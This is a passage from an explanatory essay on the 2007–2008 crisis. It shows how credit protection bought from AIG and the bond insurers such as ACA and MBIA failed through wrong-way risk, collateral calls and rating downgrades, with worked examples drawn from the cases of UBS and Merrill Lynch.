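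The home loans covered by these swaps were prime mortgages, mostly in northern and western Europe, rather than American subprime mortgages, so the wrong-way risk was indirect. If losses on American mortgages ruined AIG, the European loans might still perform well, but the banks would lose their capital relief and have to find new capital during a financial crisis. The Congressional Oversight Panel listed foreign banks that relied on AIG to meet their capital requirements among the beneficiaries of AIG's rescue. Some of these banks had also bought other swaps from AIG.

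American banks also bought AIG's protection to reduce their capital requirements, as ThinkAdvisor reports, but they had less to gain on highly rated securities. Since 2001, the Recourse Rule had tied the capital charge on many securitised assets to their credit rating. A triple-A tranche had a risk weight of 20 percent with or without protection, so a bank needed only $1.6 million of capital for every $100 million it held. Miller's (2023) study of the rule found that from early 2008 to early 2009, CDOs were the only trading assets that had a large positive association with estimated guarantees on bank holding companies' debt. This suggests that the low charge was badly out of line with the risk, though it doesn't prove that the rule led banks to buy CDOs.

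### Profit on protected tranches

The buyers of AIG's capital-relief swaps did not carry their loans at market value, so protection changed their capital more than their reported profits. Banks carry trading-book assets at market value, so protection on those assets could also produce a profit.

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, made this trade on a large scale. According to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation into the bank, UBS owned $50 billion of super-senior tranches just before the crisis. Its CDO desk had created many of them and kept them because they paid too little interest to attract outside investors. UBS also bought $20.8 billion of the tranches from other firms, according to its 2008 report to shareholders, which the journalist Felix Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

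The trade depended on cheap funding. UBS could borrow at low rates because it had a high credit rating, and it lent to all its businesses on the same terms, whatever they did with the money. A super-senior tranche paid slightly more than this internal rate. If protection cost less than the difference, the desk could buy both and keep what was left, an arrangement traders call a negative basis trade.

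Suppose a $1 billion tranche pays 0.3 percentage points a year more than the bank's cost of funds, and protection on it costs 0.1 points. The remaining 0.2 points come to $2 million a year. If the tranche lasts seven years and the bank discounts future income at 5 percent a year, this income is worth about $11.6 million today. A bank that values the tranche and the swap together, and treats the income as certain, can report that $11.6 million as profit immediately. The figures are hypothetical, but the Commission confirms that UBS recognised the return on its super-seniors at once. It adds that the positions had to be very large to be worthwhile because they yielded so little.

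The $11.6 million profit includes no allowance for the seller's failure. If there is a 2 percent chance that the tranche loses 60 percent of its value and the seller cannot pay, the expected loss is $12 million, which is more than the profit.

Bankers had a personal reason to overlook this. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Inquiry Commission's report, describes how fees, and therefore bonuses, rose with the volume of securities sold. UBS told shareholders that an imbalanced pay system had contributed to its losses, according to Swissinfo's *UBS report details bank's failings*.

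Protection also removed the tranches from the reports that senior managers read. UBS measured market risk mainly by value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. If a tranche loses $10 million and the swap on it gains $10 million, the pair has lost nothing, so a model that assumes the seller will pay shows no risk. UBS's reports on its mortgage positions gave only net figures, and most of its business lines had no limit on the gross amount. A desk could therefore add billions of dollars of protected tranches without raising the reported risk.

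Much of the protection would have been too small even if every seller had paid. UBS bought protection against only the first losses on its largest group of super-seniors, typically 2 to 4 percent of the position, because past price movements suggested that losses would never exceed that amount. The desk then counted the whole position as hedged. If a $1 billion tranche with 3 percent cover loses 20 percent of its value, the seller pays $30 million and the bank bears the other $170 million.

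This group produced about 63 percent of UBS's super-senior losses up to the end of 2007, and super-seniors accounted for about half of the bank's total losses. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* puts the total write-downs by that date at $18.7 billion, so the group lost roughly $6 billion. Wrong-way risk does not explain those losses, because UBS would have had them even if every seller had paid in full. The bank greatly overestimated its protection in two separate ways, and the failure of sellers was the less costly of the two in 2007.

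### The seller's average risk and its risk in a crisis

UBS assessed the monolines that had insured some of its tranches, relying mainly on its own internal ratings. But it did not account for a monoline becoming more likely to default as the CDOs it had insured lost value, which the Swiss Federal Banking Commission identifies as wrong-way risk. UBS also failed to consider how much it depended on a few insurers. Together, these failures led it to underestimate its counterparty risk significantly.

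An internal rating, like an agency's, averages the insurer's chance of default over good and bad years. UBS needed to know the chance of default in a year of large mortgage losses.

The capital rule was cautious for an average year. The borrower and the seller can't be more likely to fail together than the seller is to fail at all, so treating a protected loan as a claim on the seller overstates the chance of loss, as long as the estimate of the seller's own risk is right. But banks hold capital for exceptionally bad years, and the average can be a very misleading guide to those.

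Suppose a triple-A seller fails in one year in a thousand, and a mortgage crisis occurs in one year in a hundred. If the seller's failures are unrelated to mortgages, its chance of failing in a crisis year is 0.1 percent. If it fails only in mortgage crises, the chance is 10 percent. The seller deserves the same rating in both cases. Suppose also that a bank has bought protection from this seller on $10 billion of tranches that lose 40 percent of their value in a crisis. The bank's expected uncovered loss in a crisis year is $4 million in the first case and $400 million in the second. If the seller fails in a crisis, the bank loses $4 billion in the same year that it takes losses on any other mortgages it owns.

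A more accurate rating would not solve this problem, because the rating in the example is already correct. The actual sellers' ratings may also have been too high, because AIG and the monolines expected to pay almost nothing on the tranches they covered, but that would have been a separate error.

For trading positions, UBS netted a protected tranche against its protection, which left no exposure in its reports, as if the insurer could not fail. The more cautious method, treating the tranche as a claim on the insurer, would have left a $1 billion exposure to the insurer.

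### What the buyers knew

One view of the crisis is that ratings and models misled the buyers. Another is that the sellers' exposure to mortgages was obvious, and that buyers wanted protection for its effect on their capital and profits, whether or not it would ever pay out.

UBS provides good evidence for the first view. The Commission found no sign that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The bank also added to its super-seniors in the second quarter of 2007, which it would hardly have done if it had expected its insurers to fail. Managers even considered asking for permission to hold more. That year both its CDO and its mortgage-bond teams asked for higher risk limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

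This evidence has some weaknesses. The Commission relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and on interviews with people who would rather seem mistaken than reckless, and it kept its full report confidential. Individual traders also had less to lose than the bank, so one whose bonus depended on that year's profit could have bought a tranche while doubting that the insurer would still exist in seven years. Still, *The CDO Machine* similarly concludes that the industry's large CDO arrangers and guarantors kept the top tranches because they believed their own models.

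The evidence for the second view comes mainly from AIG and concerns different buyers. Habayeb states that the European banks bought their swaps to meet capital requirements, not to manage credit risk. He also records a February 2008 call in which a representative of the French bank BNP confirmed this. AIG had an interest in the argument because it used it in the memorandum to justify leaving the swaps at their book value while market prices for protection were rising.

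Even so, the terms of the contracts support him. Most let the buyer end the contract early, often when Basel II, the next version of the capital rules, took effect and lowered the capital charge on super-senior slices. The buyers let AIG choose which loans to cover, which a bank worried about its loans would have resisted. AIG based its fees on how much capital the buyer would save and how badly the buyer needed it, and ignored market prices for credit risk. In the last quarter of 2007, well after the subprime market had broken down, banks bought another $77 billion of these swaps.

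Habayeb's main evidence is that banks cancelled about $54 billion of the swaps in the first two months of 2008, even though replacement credit protection would probably have cost more than they were paying AIG. He concludes that the banks could not have wanted the swaps for credit protection. That is plausible for banks whose capital rules had just changed, but a bank that had begun to doubt AIG would also have had a reason to stop paying it for protection.

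At least one bank buying capital relief worried about AIG's ability to pay. BNP's earlier swaps had no collateral terms, but it insisted on them as its exposure to AIG grew. In February 2008, it called for $120 million in collateral on two deals. BNP's representative said that a computer system had generated the calls automatically and agreed with AIG that the formula did not measure the swaps' true value. Only 17 of the capital-relief swaps had active collateral terms at the time.

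Warnings appeared in print before the losses. As early as 2001, drafts of Basel II urged banks to deal with wrong-way risk, according to *Wrong way risk*, a sponsored article on Risk.net. Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued in a March 2007 paper that senior CDO tranches would fail in a severe recession. UBS's own research group published a good deal of material suggesting that the subprime market was deteriorating, and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?"

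UBS's internal auditors told a risk committee that losses in a falling market could quickly destroy the tranches that shielded a super-senior tranche. The committee asked for a study of the investment bank's positions, but the study was ready only after the crisis had begun.

To foresee that the protection would fail, a buyer had to combine the warnings about mortgage securities with the warning about the sellers of protection. UBS's analysts expected losses on the lower tranches but did not expect triple-A securities to suffer. A manager who believed everything they wrote would have had no reason to worry about the insurers of the top tranches.

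*Wrong way risk* makes a stronger accusation than the Swiss regulator or AIG, saying that some institutions were unaware of the risk while others chose to ignore it because they assumed the worst case would not occur. But it names no bank and cites no document, so it is much weaker evidence of what buyers knew than the regulator's findings or the terms of AIG's contracts.

The two views therefore fit different buyers. The European banks mostly knew they were paying AIG for capital relief, while UBS seems to have believed its mortgage tranches were safe. Neither the AIG memorandum nor the Swiss investigation shows what the American banks that bought AIG's protection on mortgage CDOs believed. But AIG's customers demanded tens of billions of dollars of collateral in the summer of 2008, so many of them must have considered when they signed the contracts that AIG's promise alone might not be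 enough.

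## The bond insurers: protection without collateral

Unlike AIG's customers, most customers of the bond insurers could not demand cash as their mortgage securities lost value. According to *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a review by the derivatives trade body ISDA, the insurers used their high ratings to resist posting collateral. Some contracts provided for collateral, but only after several downgrades. Until then, a buyer could rely only on the insurer's small capital and its ability to keep selling new policies.

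The insurers took on much of this risk late. ISDA reports that AIG's derivatives unit pulled back from subprime CDOs after 2005 because it saw lending standards worsening, and that the bond insurers rushed to take its place. By the end of June 2007, they had guaranteed almost $100 billion of CDOs backed by subprime mortgages, according to Fitch figures cited by Pittman (2008) in *Merrill Lynch Plans to Write Off ACA Bond Insurance*. These CDOs made up about 4 percent of the $2.4 trillion of securities they insured, but they had also guaranteed home equity loans and other mortgage bonds.

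### How an insurer could lose its rating before paying claims

Suppose an insurer has guaranteed $100 billion of securities and holds $667 million of capital and reserves, the minimum under New York's 1/150 rule. A fifth of the securities are mortgage CDOs, which analysts now expect to lose 5 percent, or $1 billion. Claims fall due over the life of the CDOs. If they are spread evenly over twenty years, the insurer pays $50 million a year, and its existing capital and reserves alone would cover the first thirteen years. Discounted at 5 percent a year, all twenty years of claims are worth about $623 million today. That is $44 million less than the insurer holds, so it is still solvent.

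But $44 million is almost nothing behind $100 billion of guarantees, and no agency would rate such a company triple-A. The agencies tested whether an insurer could pay its claims in a severe downturn and still have the capital its grade required. When they raised their estimate of mortgage losses, an insurer could fail the test without having received any claims. Standard & Poor's (S&P) took rating actions on six insurers in December 2007 because it expected the mortgage securities they covered to perform worse, according to the announcement quoted in Calculated Risk's *S&P Takes Rating Actions On Six Bond Insurers, ACA Cut to CCC* (2007).

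After a downgrade, the premiums that would have helped pay claims stop growing, and new capital becomes expensive just when the company needs it. Insurance regulators were watching for insolvency, which comes later, if at all. Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, admitted at the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *The State of the Bond Insurance Industry* in February 2008 that a triple-A rating and solvency were different things, and that the rating might matter as much for these companies.

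A downgrade affects every guarantee the insurer has written, including the $80 billion in the example that is unrelated to mortgage CDOs. How much each buyer loses depends on what the protection is worth at the time. In an example from ISDA, a bank owns $5 billion of insured CDOs whose market value falls to $3 billion. The insurance would be worth $2 billion if the insurer were certain to pay. The bank decides that the insurer's weakness reduces that value by three quarters, so it deducts $1.5 billion from its profits as a credit valuation adjustment. If the bank had judged the insurer equally weak while the CDOs were still worth $5 billion, it would have deducted almost nothing.

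Dinallo also warned that banks would need more capital. If a bank had counted a security as triple-A because of the insurance, a downgrade of the insurer might force the bank to count the security as triple-B, on top of writing down its value.

### ACA

ACA Financial Guaranty, a small insurer with a single-A rating, was the first to collapse. By 30 September 2007 it had sold swaps on $70 billion of bonds, according to a New York Times figure cited by Salon (2007). Its statutory capital on that date was about $426 million, or $1 for every $164 of bonds, as reported in The Bond Buyer's *ACA Gets Mid-January Deadline* (2007).

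ACA's swaps had stricter collateral terms than those of other bond insurers. If S&P cut ACA's rating below A-minus, ACA had to post collateral equal to the full market loss on the swaps. A Financial Times report quoted in Calculated Risk's *ACA Capital* (2007) attributes this term to ACA's rating, which was well below the industry's usual triple-A.

S&P put that rating under review in November 2007. ACA had recently lost a $150 million credit facility because its book value had fallen below the required minimum, according to The Bond Buyer's *S&P Puts ACA Financial Guaranty on Credit Watch Negative*. ACA's treasurer confirmed that a downgrade would make the company insolvent, so S&P's decision could cause the very failure whose likelihood it was estimating.

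On 19 December S&P published a stress test of the insurers. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2007) excerpted it in *S&P*. By S&P's measure, ACA had a capital cushion of about $650 million, and its losses in the stress case would exceed that by nearly $2.2 billion. That puts the losses at about $2.85 billion, or roughly 4 percent of the bonds ACA's swaps covered. S&P cut ACA's rating by 12 levels, from A to CCC.

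Under its contracts, ACA now had to post about $1.7 billion in collateral, four times its statutory capital. An ACA executive told The Bond Buyer that S&P's models were "Armageddon scenarios" and that the company had previously heard it had more than enough capital. The scenarios looked less extreme nine days after the downgrade, when Merrill Lynch, one of ACA's customers, valued its claims on ACA at $1.9 billion. That was more than the collateral ACA supposedly owed all its customers combined, so the $1.7 billion figure was probably based on older or more generous prices.

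ACA's customers did not enforce the collateral clause. On the day of the downgrade they agreed to wait until 18 January. ACA later announced a fourth such agreement, which suspended their rights to collateral and early termination until the end of May (The Bond Buyer, *ACA Capital Forbearance Extended Until May 30, 2008*, 2008). If they had insisted on payment, they would have pushed ACA into insolvency and competed with municipal policyholders for its money, collecting at most about 25 cents on the dollar. The clause gave them a right to ACA's cash only after its rating had collapsed, when ACA didn't have enough to pay them.

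ACA's customers soon faced losses too. Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce said on the day of the downgrade that it might write down $2 billion on subprime securities insured through ACA (Richard, 2007, *Ambac, MBIA Outlook Lowered by S&P, ACA Cut to CCC*). In January the bank sold more than C$2.75 billion of new shares to rebuild its capital.

### The larger insurers lose their ratings

None of the larger insurers lost its triple-A rating from S&P in December. All of those in the table below did within six months.

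| Insurer | S&P's position on 19 December 2007 | S&P's later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| FGIC | Triple-A, under review | Cut to AA on 31 January |
| Security Capital Assurance | Triple-A, negative outlook | Under review from 31 January, cut in February |
| CIFG | Triple-A, negative outlook | Cut to A-plus on 12 March |
| MBIA | Triple-A, negative outlook | Under review from 31 January, cut in early June |
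| Ambac | Triple-A, negative outlook | Affirmed on 12 March, cut in early June |

In the December test, FGIC's losses were large enough to push its capital below the triple-A standard. S&P lowered MBIA's outlook because MBIA's stress losses were large relative to its $2.75 billion capital cushion.

MBIA had been trying to reduce its capital only months earlier. In the spring of 2007 it asked New York's insurance department for permission to pay a $1 billion dividend, which Dinallo's predecessor had already approved. Dinallo, who was worried about subprime lending, allowed half of the dividend and refused the rest that summer, while every agency still rated MBIA triple-A. By February 2008 his department had helped MBIA raise about $1 billion by selling a note.

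Traders lost confidence in the insurers sooner than the rating agencies did. On 17 January, S&P raised its projected losses for the industry by 20 percent. That day, five years of protection on $10 million of MBIA's bonds cost $3.15 million up front and $500,000 a year, according to Pittman. A buyer would have paid a total of $5.65 million if MBIA survived the five years. MBIA still had its triple-A rating at the time.

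On 31 January, S&P cut FGIC's rating and put MBIA and the insurance companies of Security Capital Assurance under review (announcement quoted in Calculated Risk, 2008, *S&P Cuts FGIC To AA; MBIA, XLCA On Watch Neg*). Dinallo had already begun looking for a rescue. On 22 January, the rating agencies told him that the industry needed about $5 billion of new capital and might need another $10 billion. The next day he met the banks that had bought protection and discussed investing $5 billion, with another $10 billion in reserve.

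Even the full $15 billion was about 0.6 percent of the securities the industry insured. A bank that invested in its insurer would have lost both its investment and its protection if the insurer failed. By mid-February, Dinallo had told the House Committee on Financial Services that the talks could end differently for each company.

S&P's treatment of CIFG shows how one downgrade could lead to another. S&P affirmed CIFG's triple-A rating in February, then cut it by four levels less than a month later (Calculated Risk, 2008, *S&P Cuts CIFG, Moody's, S&P confirm Ambac's AAA*). It cited CIFG's reduced sales of new policies, the departure of senior staff and recent downgrades by other agencies, which together would make it harder for the company to win acceptance in the market. These problems are mostly consequences of a bond insurer already being in trouble, and S&P could have cited them even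 if CIFG had never paid a claim.

Ambac, the second-largest insurer, lost $3.3 billion in the last quarter of 2007. It still sold $304.5 million of new business that quarter by its own measure, 3 percent less than a year earlier, according to The Bond Buyer's *Ambac Reports $3.3B Losses in 4Q*. Its chief executive, Michael Callen, thought the agencies and the market were underestimating the company. S&P and Moody's confirmed its triple-A rating on 12 March.

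Investors had expected S&P's June downgrade of Ambac and MBIA for months. Even so, the yearly cost of protecting $10 million of debt of Ambac's insurance company rose within about a week from $957,000 to $1.59 million, according to the Risk.net article *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*. The rise suggests that losing the rating did damage beyond the bad news about mortgages, which investors already knew. Part of the increase may have come from the announcement that Moody's was also reviewing both firms.

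The downgrades of FGIC and Ambac probably brought forward failures that mortgage claims would have caused anyway. Later events make it hard to believe that the rating agencies destroyed companies that could have paid their claims over time. In 2010, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *WI Regulators Take Control of Ambac's Bad MBS*, Wisconsin regulators took control of $35 billion of Ambac's worst mortgage-related policies and moved them into a separate account, while FGIC was trying to repair a severe capital shortage. In 2024 FGIC was still proposing to pay policyholders about $1.84 billion to discharge claims under its remaining policies.

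Security Capital Assurance changed its name to Syncora. By late 2011 most of the bond insurers had gone out of business, and ISDA said that effectively only one still wrote new policies.

### Merrill Lynch's hedges

Merrill Lynch was the largest underwriter of CDOs and kept many of their super-senior tranches. It bought protection on most of these tranches from bond insurers, other insurers and other firms. In its quarterly reports, it subtracted the protection from the holdings and showed the difference as its net exposure.

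| Billions of dollars | 28 September 2007 | 28 December 2007 | 28 March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-senior CDO holdings | 46.1 | 30.4 | 26.3 |
| Protection on them | 31.3 | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| Reported net exposure | 14.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Merrill measured both holdings and protection after gains and losses, so the first two lines of the table fall by the same amount when a fully protected tranche loses value. As in UBS's reports, the net figure does not show how much the sellers owe. On that basis, Merrill had $23.6 billion of protection at the end of December, including $13.8 billion from bond insurers.

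In January 2008 some news reports put Merrill's write-down on these insurers at $3.1 billion and others at $2.6 billion. Both figures are correct, because $3.1 billion was the write-down on all its hedges with bond insurers, and $2.6 billion of that related to super-senior tranches of American CDOs backed by mortgages and similar debts (Merrill Lynch 2008).

Of Merrill's $2.6 billion write-down, $1.9 billion was for protection from ACA, which Merrill wrote down to zero. The other $0.7 billion was an allowance for the weakness of insurers that still had triple-A ratings, and Merrill continued to value its protection from them at $3.5 billion. Pittman reported that Merrill was writing off the full $2.6 billion because the protection was worthless, but that was true only of ACA's part. The text of Merrill's release also attributed the whole write-down to a single junk-rated firm, which the release's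 table of exposures contradicts.

The next table combines Merrill Lynch's December figures with the March figures from its *Form 8-K* (2008), published in April. It covers only protection on the super-senior tranches.

| Date and insurer's rating | Amount protected ($ billion) | Gain on the swaps ($ billion) | Total written off ($ billion) | Value left ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December, triple-A | 13.2 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
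| December, junk or unrated | 6.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| **December, all** | **19.9** | **6.1** | **2.6** | **3.5** |
| March, triple-A | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| March, single-A | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| March, junk or unrated | 6.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| **March, all** | **18.8** | **7.8** | **4.8** | **3.0** |

In April Merrill announced a further write-down of $3.0 billion on its insurer hedges, of which $2.2 billion related to the super-senior tranches. These tranches had lost more value during the quarter, so the gains on Merrill's swaps grew by $1.8 billion. A hedge should gain value when the asset it covers loses value, but after the write-down the protection on these tranches was worth $0.4 billion less than at the start of the quarter.

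In the March figures, tranches protected by insurers that were still triple-A had lost 25 percent of the protected amount, while those protected by insurers now rated single-A had lost 64 percent. The insurers that owed Merrill the most per dollar of protection were therefore among those that had been downgraded. Insurers without a triple-A rating had sold 64 percent of the protection, but Merrill's claims on them made up 78 percent of its total gain on the swaps. There are too few insurers for this to be much of a statistical test, but wrong-way risk would produce this pattern.

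As a precaution, Merrill had bought $2.0 billion of credit default swaps on the insurers themselves. These swaps are not in the table. In the first quarter it also stopped relying on $1.1 billion of protection from a highly rated insurer because it judged those hedges ineffective, so the amount protected fell between December and March.

Most of Merrill's losses in the last quarter of 2007 came from risk it had kept. It wrote down its CDO positions by $9.9 billion after counting its hedges at full value, nearly four times the $2.6 billion it deducted for its insurers' weakness on the same kind of assets. Risk.net's article *Merrill Lynch startles market with end-of-day news on losses* reports that Merrill deducted another $2.9 billion for the insurers in the second quarter of 2008, which brought the total for nine months to about $9 billion. Shortly afterward, Merrill sold most of the tranches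 and settled with one of the insurers.

### Losses at other banks

ISDA estimated from the filings of twelve large banks that they had deducted about $54 billion between 2007 and 2010 to account for the weakness of bond insurers. The amounts differed between banks, as the figures for the four with the largest deductions show.

| Bank | Deductions, 2007–2010 ($ billion) | Deductions in 2008 ($ billion) | Deductions as a share of 2006 equity | All mortgage-related losses ($ billion) |
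|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | 13.5 | 10.4 | 34.6% | 39.8 |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | 12.0 | 6.6 | 11.6% | 19.8 |
| UBS | 7.8 | 7.0 | 19.1% | 33.1 |
| Citigroup | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6.2% | 42.6 |

Bank of America bought Merrill at the end of 2008, so Merrill's row stops there. The total is an estimate because banks disclosed different things. Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan, for example, gave no figure, and ISDA counted them as zero. ISDA also had an interest in showing that banks had lost little on ordinary derivatives by comparison. The figures are accounting deductions that banks made before most of the claims fell due, and some banks later reversed part of them when they settled with the insurers.

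Much of the damage came from protection on assets other than subprime CDOs. Besides its super-senior hedges, Merrill had bought $50.3 billion of protection on other assets, including corporate CDOs and securities backed by commercial mortgages. This protection accounted for $7.0 billion of its $13.5 billion in deductions. UBS's protection from bond insurers peaked at $21.3 billion at the end of 2007. In 2008, the bank wrote off 63 percent of the value of its protection on subprime CDOs and 48 percent on other assets. A bank that had avoided American mortgages but insured its corporate CDOs with one of these companies would still have taken a loss, because the insurer's capital had to cover claims on both.

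### Why holders of municipal bonds lost money

Bond insurers had guaranteed about half of the $2.6 trillion of American municipal debt. Few of these bonds were in danger, because less than 1 percent of municipal bonds default. When S&P cut ACA to CCC, one bond dealer reminded his customers that the towns and authorities whose bonds ACA had insured were still paying from their own resources (Abrams 2007, *ACA Downgrade Does Not Impair Issuers' Ability To Pay*). One of these issuers, Aurora, had its own BBB-plus rating.

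But once an insured bond loses the insurer's rating, investors price it like other bonds of the issuer's own credit quality. Suppose a town's ten-year bond pays 4 percent a year and investors now want 4.5 percent. Its price falls by about 4 percent, although the town has never missed a payment. An investor who holds the bond to maturity still receives every promised payment, but one who has to sell earlier takes the loss.

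Some investors did have to consider selling. Erik Sirri of the Securities and Exchange Commission told the House Committee on Financial Services that certain mutual funds had to keep at least 80 percent of their assets in bonds insured by a triple-A company. If the insurers were downgraded, those funds would need to change their policies or find other bonds. Money market funds, which hold short-term debt, depended on banks' promises to buy the bonds if nobody else would, and most of those promises lapsed if the bonds' ratings fell too far.

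The quickest damage came in auction-rate securities, which are long-term debts with interest rates reset at regular auctions. In early 2008 many auctions attracted too few bidders, so holders who wanted to sell could not, and issuers had to pay higher rates. The rate on insured sewer bonds issued by Jefferson County, Alabama, rose from 3 to 10 percent in February. Jefferson County was an extreme case, since it was heavily in debt and went bankrupt in 2011, but other municipalities were also paying 10 percent or more on short-term debt.

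The effect on ordinary municipal bonds is harder to measure. Their interest is usually exempt from federal tax, so they normally yield less than Treasury bonds. In the first quarter of 2008 the yield on ten-year triple-A municipal bonds rose from 93 to 111 percent of the Treasury yield, according to *US Research Quarterly 2008 Q1* (2008) from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body. Not all of that rise was due to the insurers, because frightened investors were buying Treasuries, which lowers the Treasury yield and raises the ratio even if municipal yields stay the same. By early May the ratio had fallen to 98.6 percent.

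ACA's insurance on municipal bonds seems to have lost most of its value before the downgrade. S&P lowered ratings on more than 3,000 ACA-insured debts, cutting nearly 2,400 of them to CCC. Yet traders told The Bond Buyer that they expected little immediate effect on prices, because investors had increasingly been pricing the bonds as if they were uninsured. An official who arranged borrowing for New Jersey's hospitals thought the hospitals could still sell bonds but might have to pay a little more.

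Most of these bondholders did not face wrong-way risk. A collapse in mortgage CDOs could ruin an insurer without making a water authority in Ohio much more likely to default, so the insurer would usually fail when it owed the bondholder nothing. The bonds lost their insured rating because the same capital also backed guarantees on the banks' CDOs. Dinallo's priority was to protect municipal policyholders. Among other options, he discussed splitting each insurer into two companies, one holding the municipal policies and the other the mortgage guarantees. That would have made the municipal bonds safer, but the banks would have had a claim only on the weaker company.

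## AIG: protection backed by collateral

Most buyers of AIG's protection on mortgage CDOs were safer than the bond insurers' customers, because they had a right to collateral and could keep it if AIG failed. But having to post collateral meant AIG could run out of cash before any of the assets defaulted. By 16 September 2008, the day of its rescue, AIG had posted $22.4 billion on this protection and buyers were demanding another $11.4 billion.

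### The swap book

*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that AIG's credit default swaps covered $527 billion of debt at the end of 2007, slightly less than the Inquiry Commission's figure. Apart from the capital-relief swaps, they covered $70 billion of corporate debt and $78 billion of multi-sector CDOs. The Congressional Oversight Panel attributes more than 90 percent of AIG Financial Products' unrealised losses in 2007 and 2008 to the swaps on multi-sector CDOs. Of the unit's roughly 44,000 contracts, 125 caused most of the losses.

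Selling a swap is much like borrowing money to buy the protected bond. Suppose an investor borrows $50 at 5 percent and buys a risky bond that pays 15 percent. If the bond pays in full, the investor earns $5 after interest. If only $30 comes back, the investor owes $52.50 and loses $22.50. A swap on the same bond gives its seller the same small gains and large losses, but no loan or bond appears on the seller's balance sheet.

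AIG had $1.06 trillion of assets and about $96 billion of equity, a ratio of 11 to 1. Counting the swaps as assets bought with borrowed money raises the ratio to about 16 to 1. That calculation treats prime European mortgages and subprime CDOs as equally risky, so it measures the size of AIG's position better than its risk.

AIG's bet on American property remained one-sided. Financial Products decided in December 2005 to stop covering new subprime CDOs, but it kept the swaps it had already sold. The hedges it added in 2006 were tiny compared with those swaps. The managers of many of the CDOs could also replace old mortgage bonds with new ones. Partly for this reason, by September 2008 about a quarter of the securities behind the multi-sector swaps dated from 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were at their worst.

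### How a collateral call worked

The amount of collateral AIG owed depended on the market value of the CDO tranche, the tranche's credit rating and AIG's own rating. Most contracts required no collateral for a small initial fall in value, and the size of this threshold often depended on AIG's rating. McDonald and Paulson give three examples from December 2007. Goldman Sachs had swaps on $17.1 billion of assets, with a threshold of 4 percent as long as AIG's rating stayed in the double-A range. Société Générale had swaps on $18.6 billion, with a threshold of 8 percent that depended on the ratings of both AIG and the protected asset. Royal Bank of Scotland had swaps on $1.35 billion, with no threshold.

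Suppose a bank has bought protection from AIG on a $1 billion tranche, with a 4 percent threshold, or $40 million. If the tranche's price falls to 90 cents on the dollar, the loss in value is $100 million and the bank can demand $60 million in collateral. At 70 cents the total collateral required rises to $260 million, so AIG has to post another $200 million. If the price then recovers to 80 cents, the bank has to return $100 million, because collateral is a deposit against a possible loss, not a final payment.

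| Price of the $1 billion tranche | Fall in value | Collateral with an 8% threshold | Collateral with a 4% threshold | Collateral with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 cents | $30 million | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| 90 cents | $100 million | $20 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| 70 cents | $300 million | $220 million | $260 million | $300 million |

If the tranche is at 90 cents and a downgrade of AIG cuts the threshold from 8 percent to zero, the collateral AIG must post rises from $20 million to $100 million, even though the tranche's value hasn't changed. McDonald and Paulson point out that the unsecured amount is in effect a loan from the buyer to AIG. A downgrade makes that loan due immediately, just as other lenders are becoming reluctant to lend to AIG.

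Collateral removes most of the buyer's wrong-way risk. If AIG fails when the tranche is at 70 cents on the dollar, a buyer with a 4 percent threshold holds $260 million against a loss of $300 million. A bond insurer's customer with no collateral would have a $300 million claim on a bankrupt company. But the buyer is protected only if AIG has already paid the collateral, and all the other buyers are calling for cash at the same time. If no buyer had a threshold, a fall of 10 cents on the dollar across the $78 billion book would entitle them to $7.8 billion, about as much cash as AIG's parent company had on 12 September 2008.

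AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, later argued that the company should have stopped selling protection on multi-sector CDOs when it lost its triple-A rating in March 2005, because buyers could then demand more collateral. The Oversight Panel found no evidence that he had pressed for this at the time, when he was no longer chief executive but was still a large shareholder. According to McDonald and Paulson, AIG sold more than half of its credit default swaps after the two downgrades of 2005.

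### What the risk model left out

AIG's model estimated whether losses on a CDO's assets would eventually reach the super-senior tranche. According to the working-paper version of *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014), AIG structured its swaps so that the model showed no loss with 99.85 percent confidence, in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War.

The model did not estimate how far the tranche's market price could fall in the meantime, or how much cash AIG would then have to post. Both amounts can be much larger than the expected loss. Suppose a $1 billion tranche has a 2 percent chance of losing half its value, so the expected loss is $10 million. If frightened investors will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, and AIG must post collateral for any decline beyond 4 percent, the protection buyer can demand $160 million. AIG has to post the cash even if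 it believes, perhaps correctly, that the market price is too low.

AIG's first loss from an actual credit event was $15 million, in the last quarter of 2008. By the end of September 2008, it had already posted about $32 billion of collateral on its multi-sector swaps. AIG had agreed to post collateral whether or not the losses turned out to be permanent, so it owed the collateral even if the assets would eventually have paid in full.

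In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, the head of Financial Products, told investors that he could not imagine AIG "losing $1 in any of those transactions". He stood by the statement in testimony reported in Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010), saying he had meant economic losses and had been truthful about the unrealised accounting losses. The distinction was real, but it did not help investors judge whether AIG could meet its collateral calls.

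AIG reported $11.5 billion of accounting losses on the swaps for 2007, nearly all in the last quarter. The total was more than it expected to lose on the assets even in a severe downturn. Its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found a material weakness in how AIG valued the swaps. Market prices had become scarce, AIG lacked the staff and controls to check its new valuation model properly, and Financial Products did not share enough information with the parent company.

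The Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's regulator, also missed the danger. *September 2008*, another chapter of the Inquiry Commission's report, says the office carried out a limited review of Financial Products a week before Goldman's first collateral demand, concluded that the risk in the swap book was too small to measure, and postponed a closer look.

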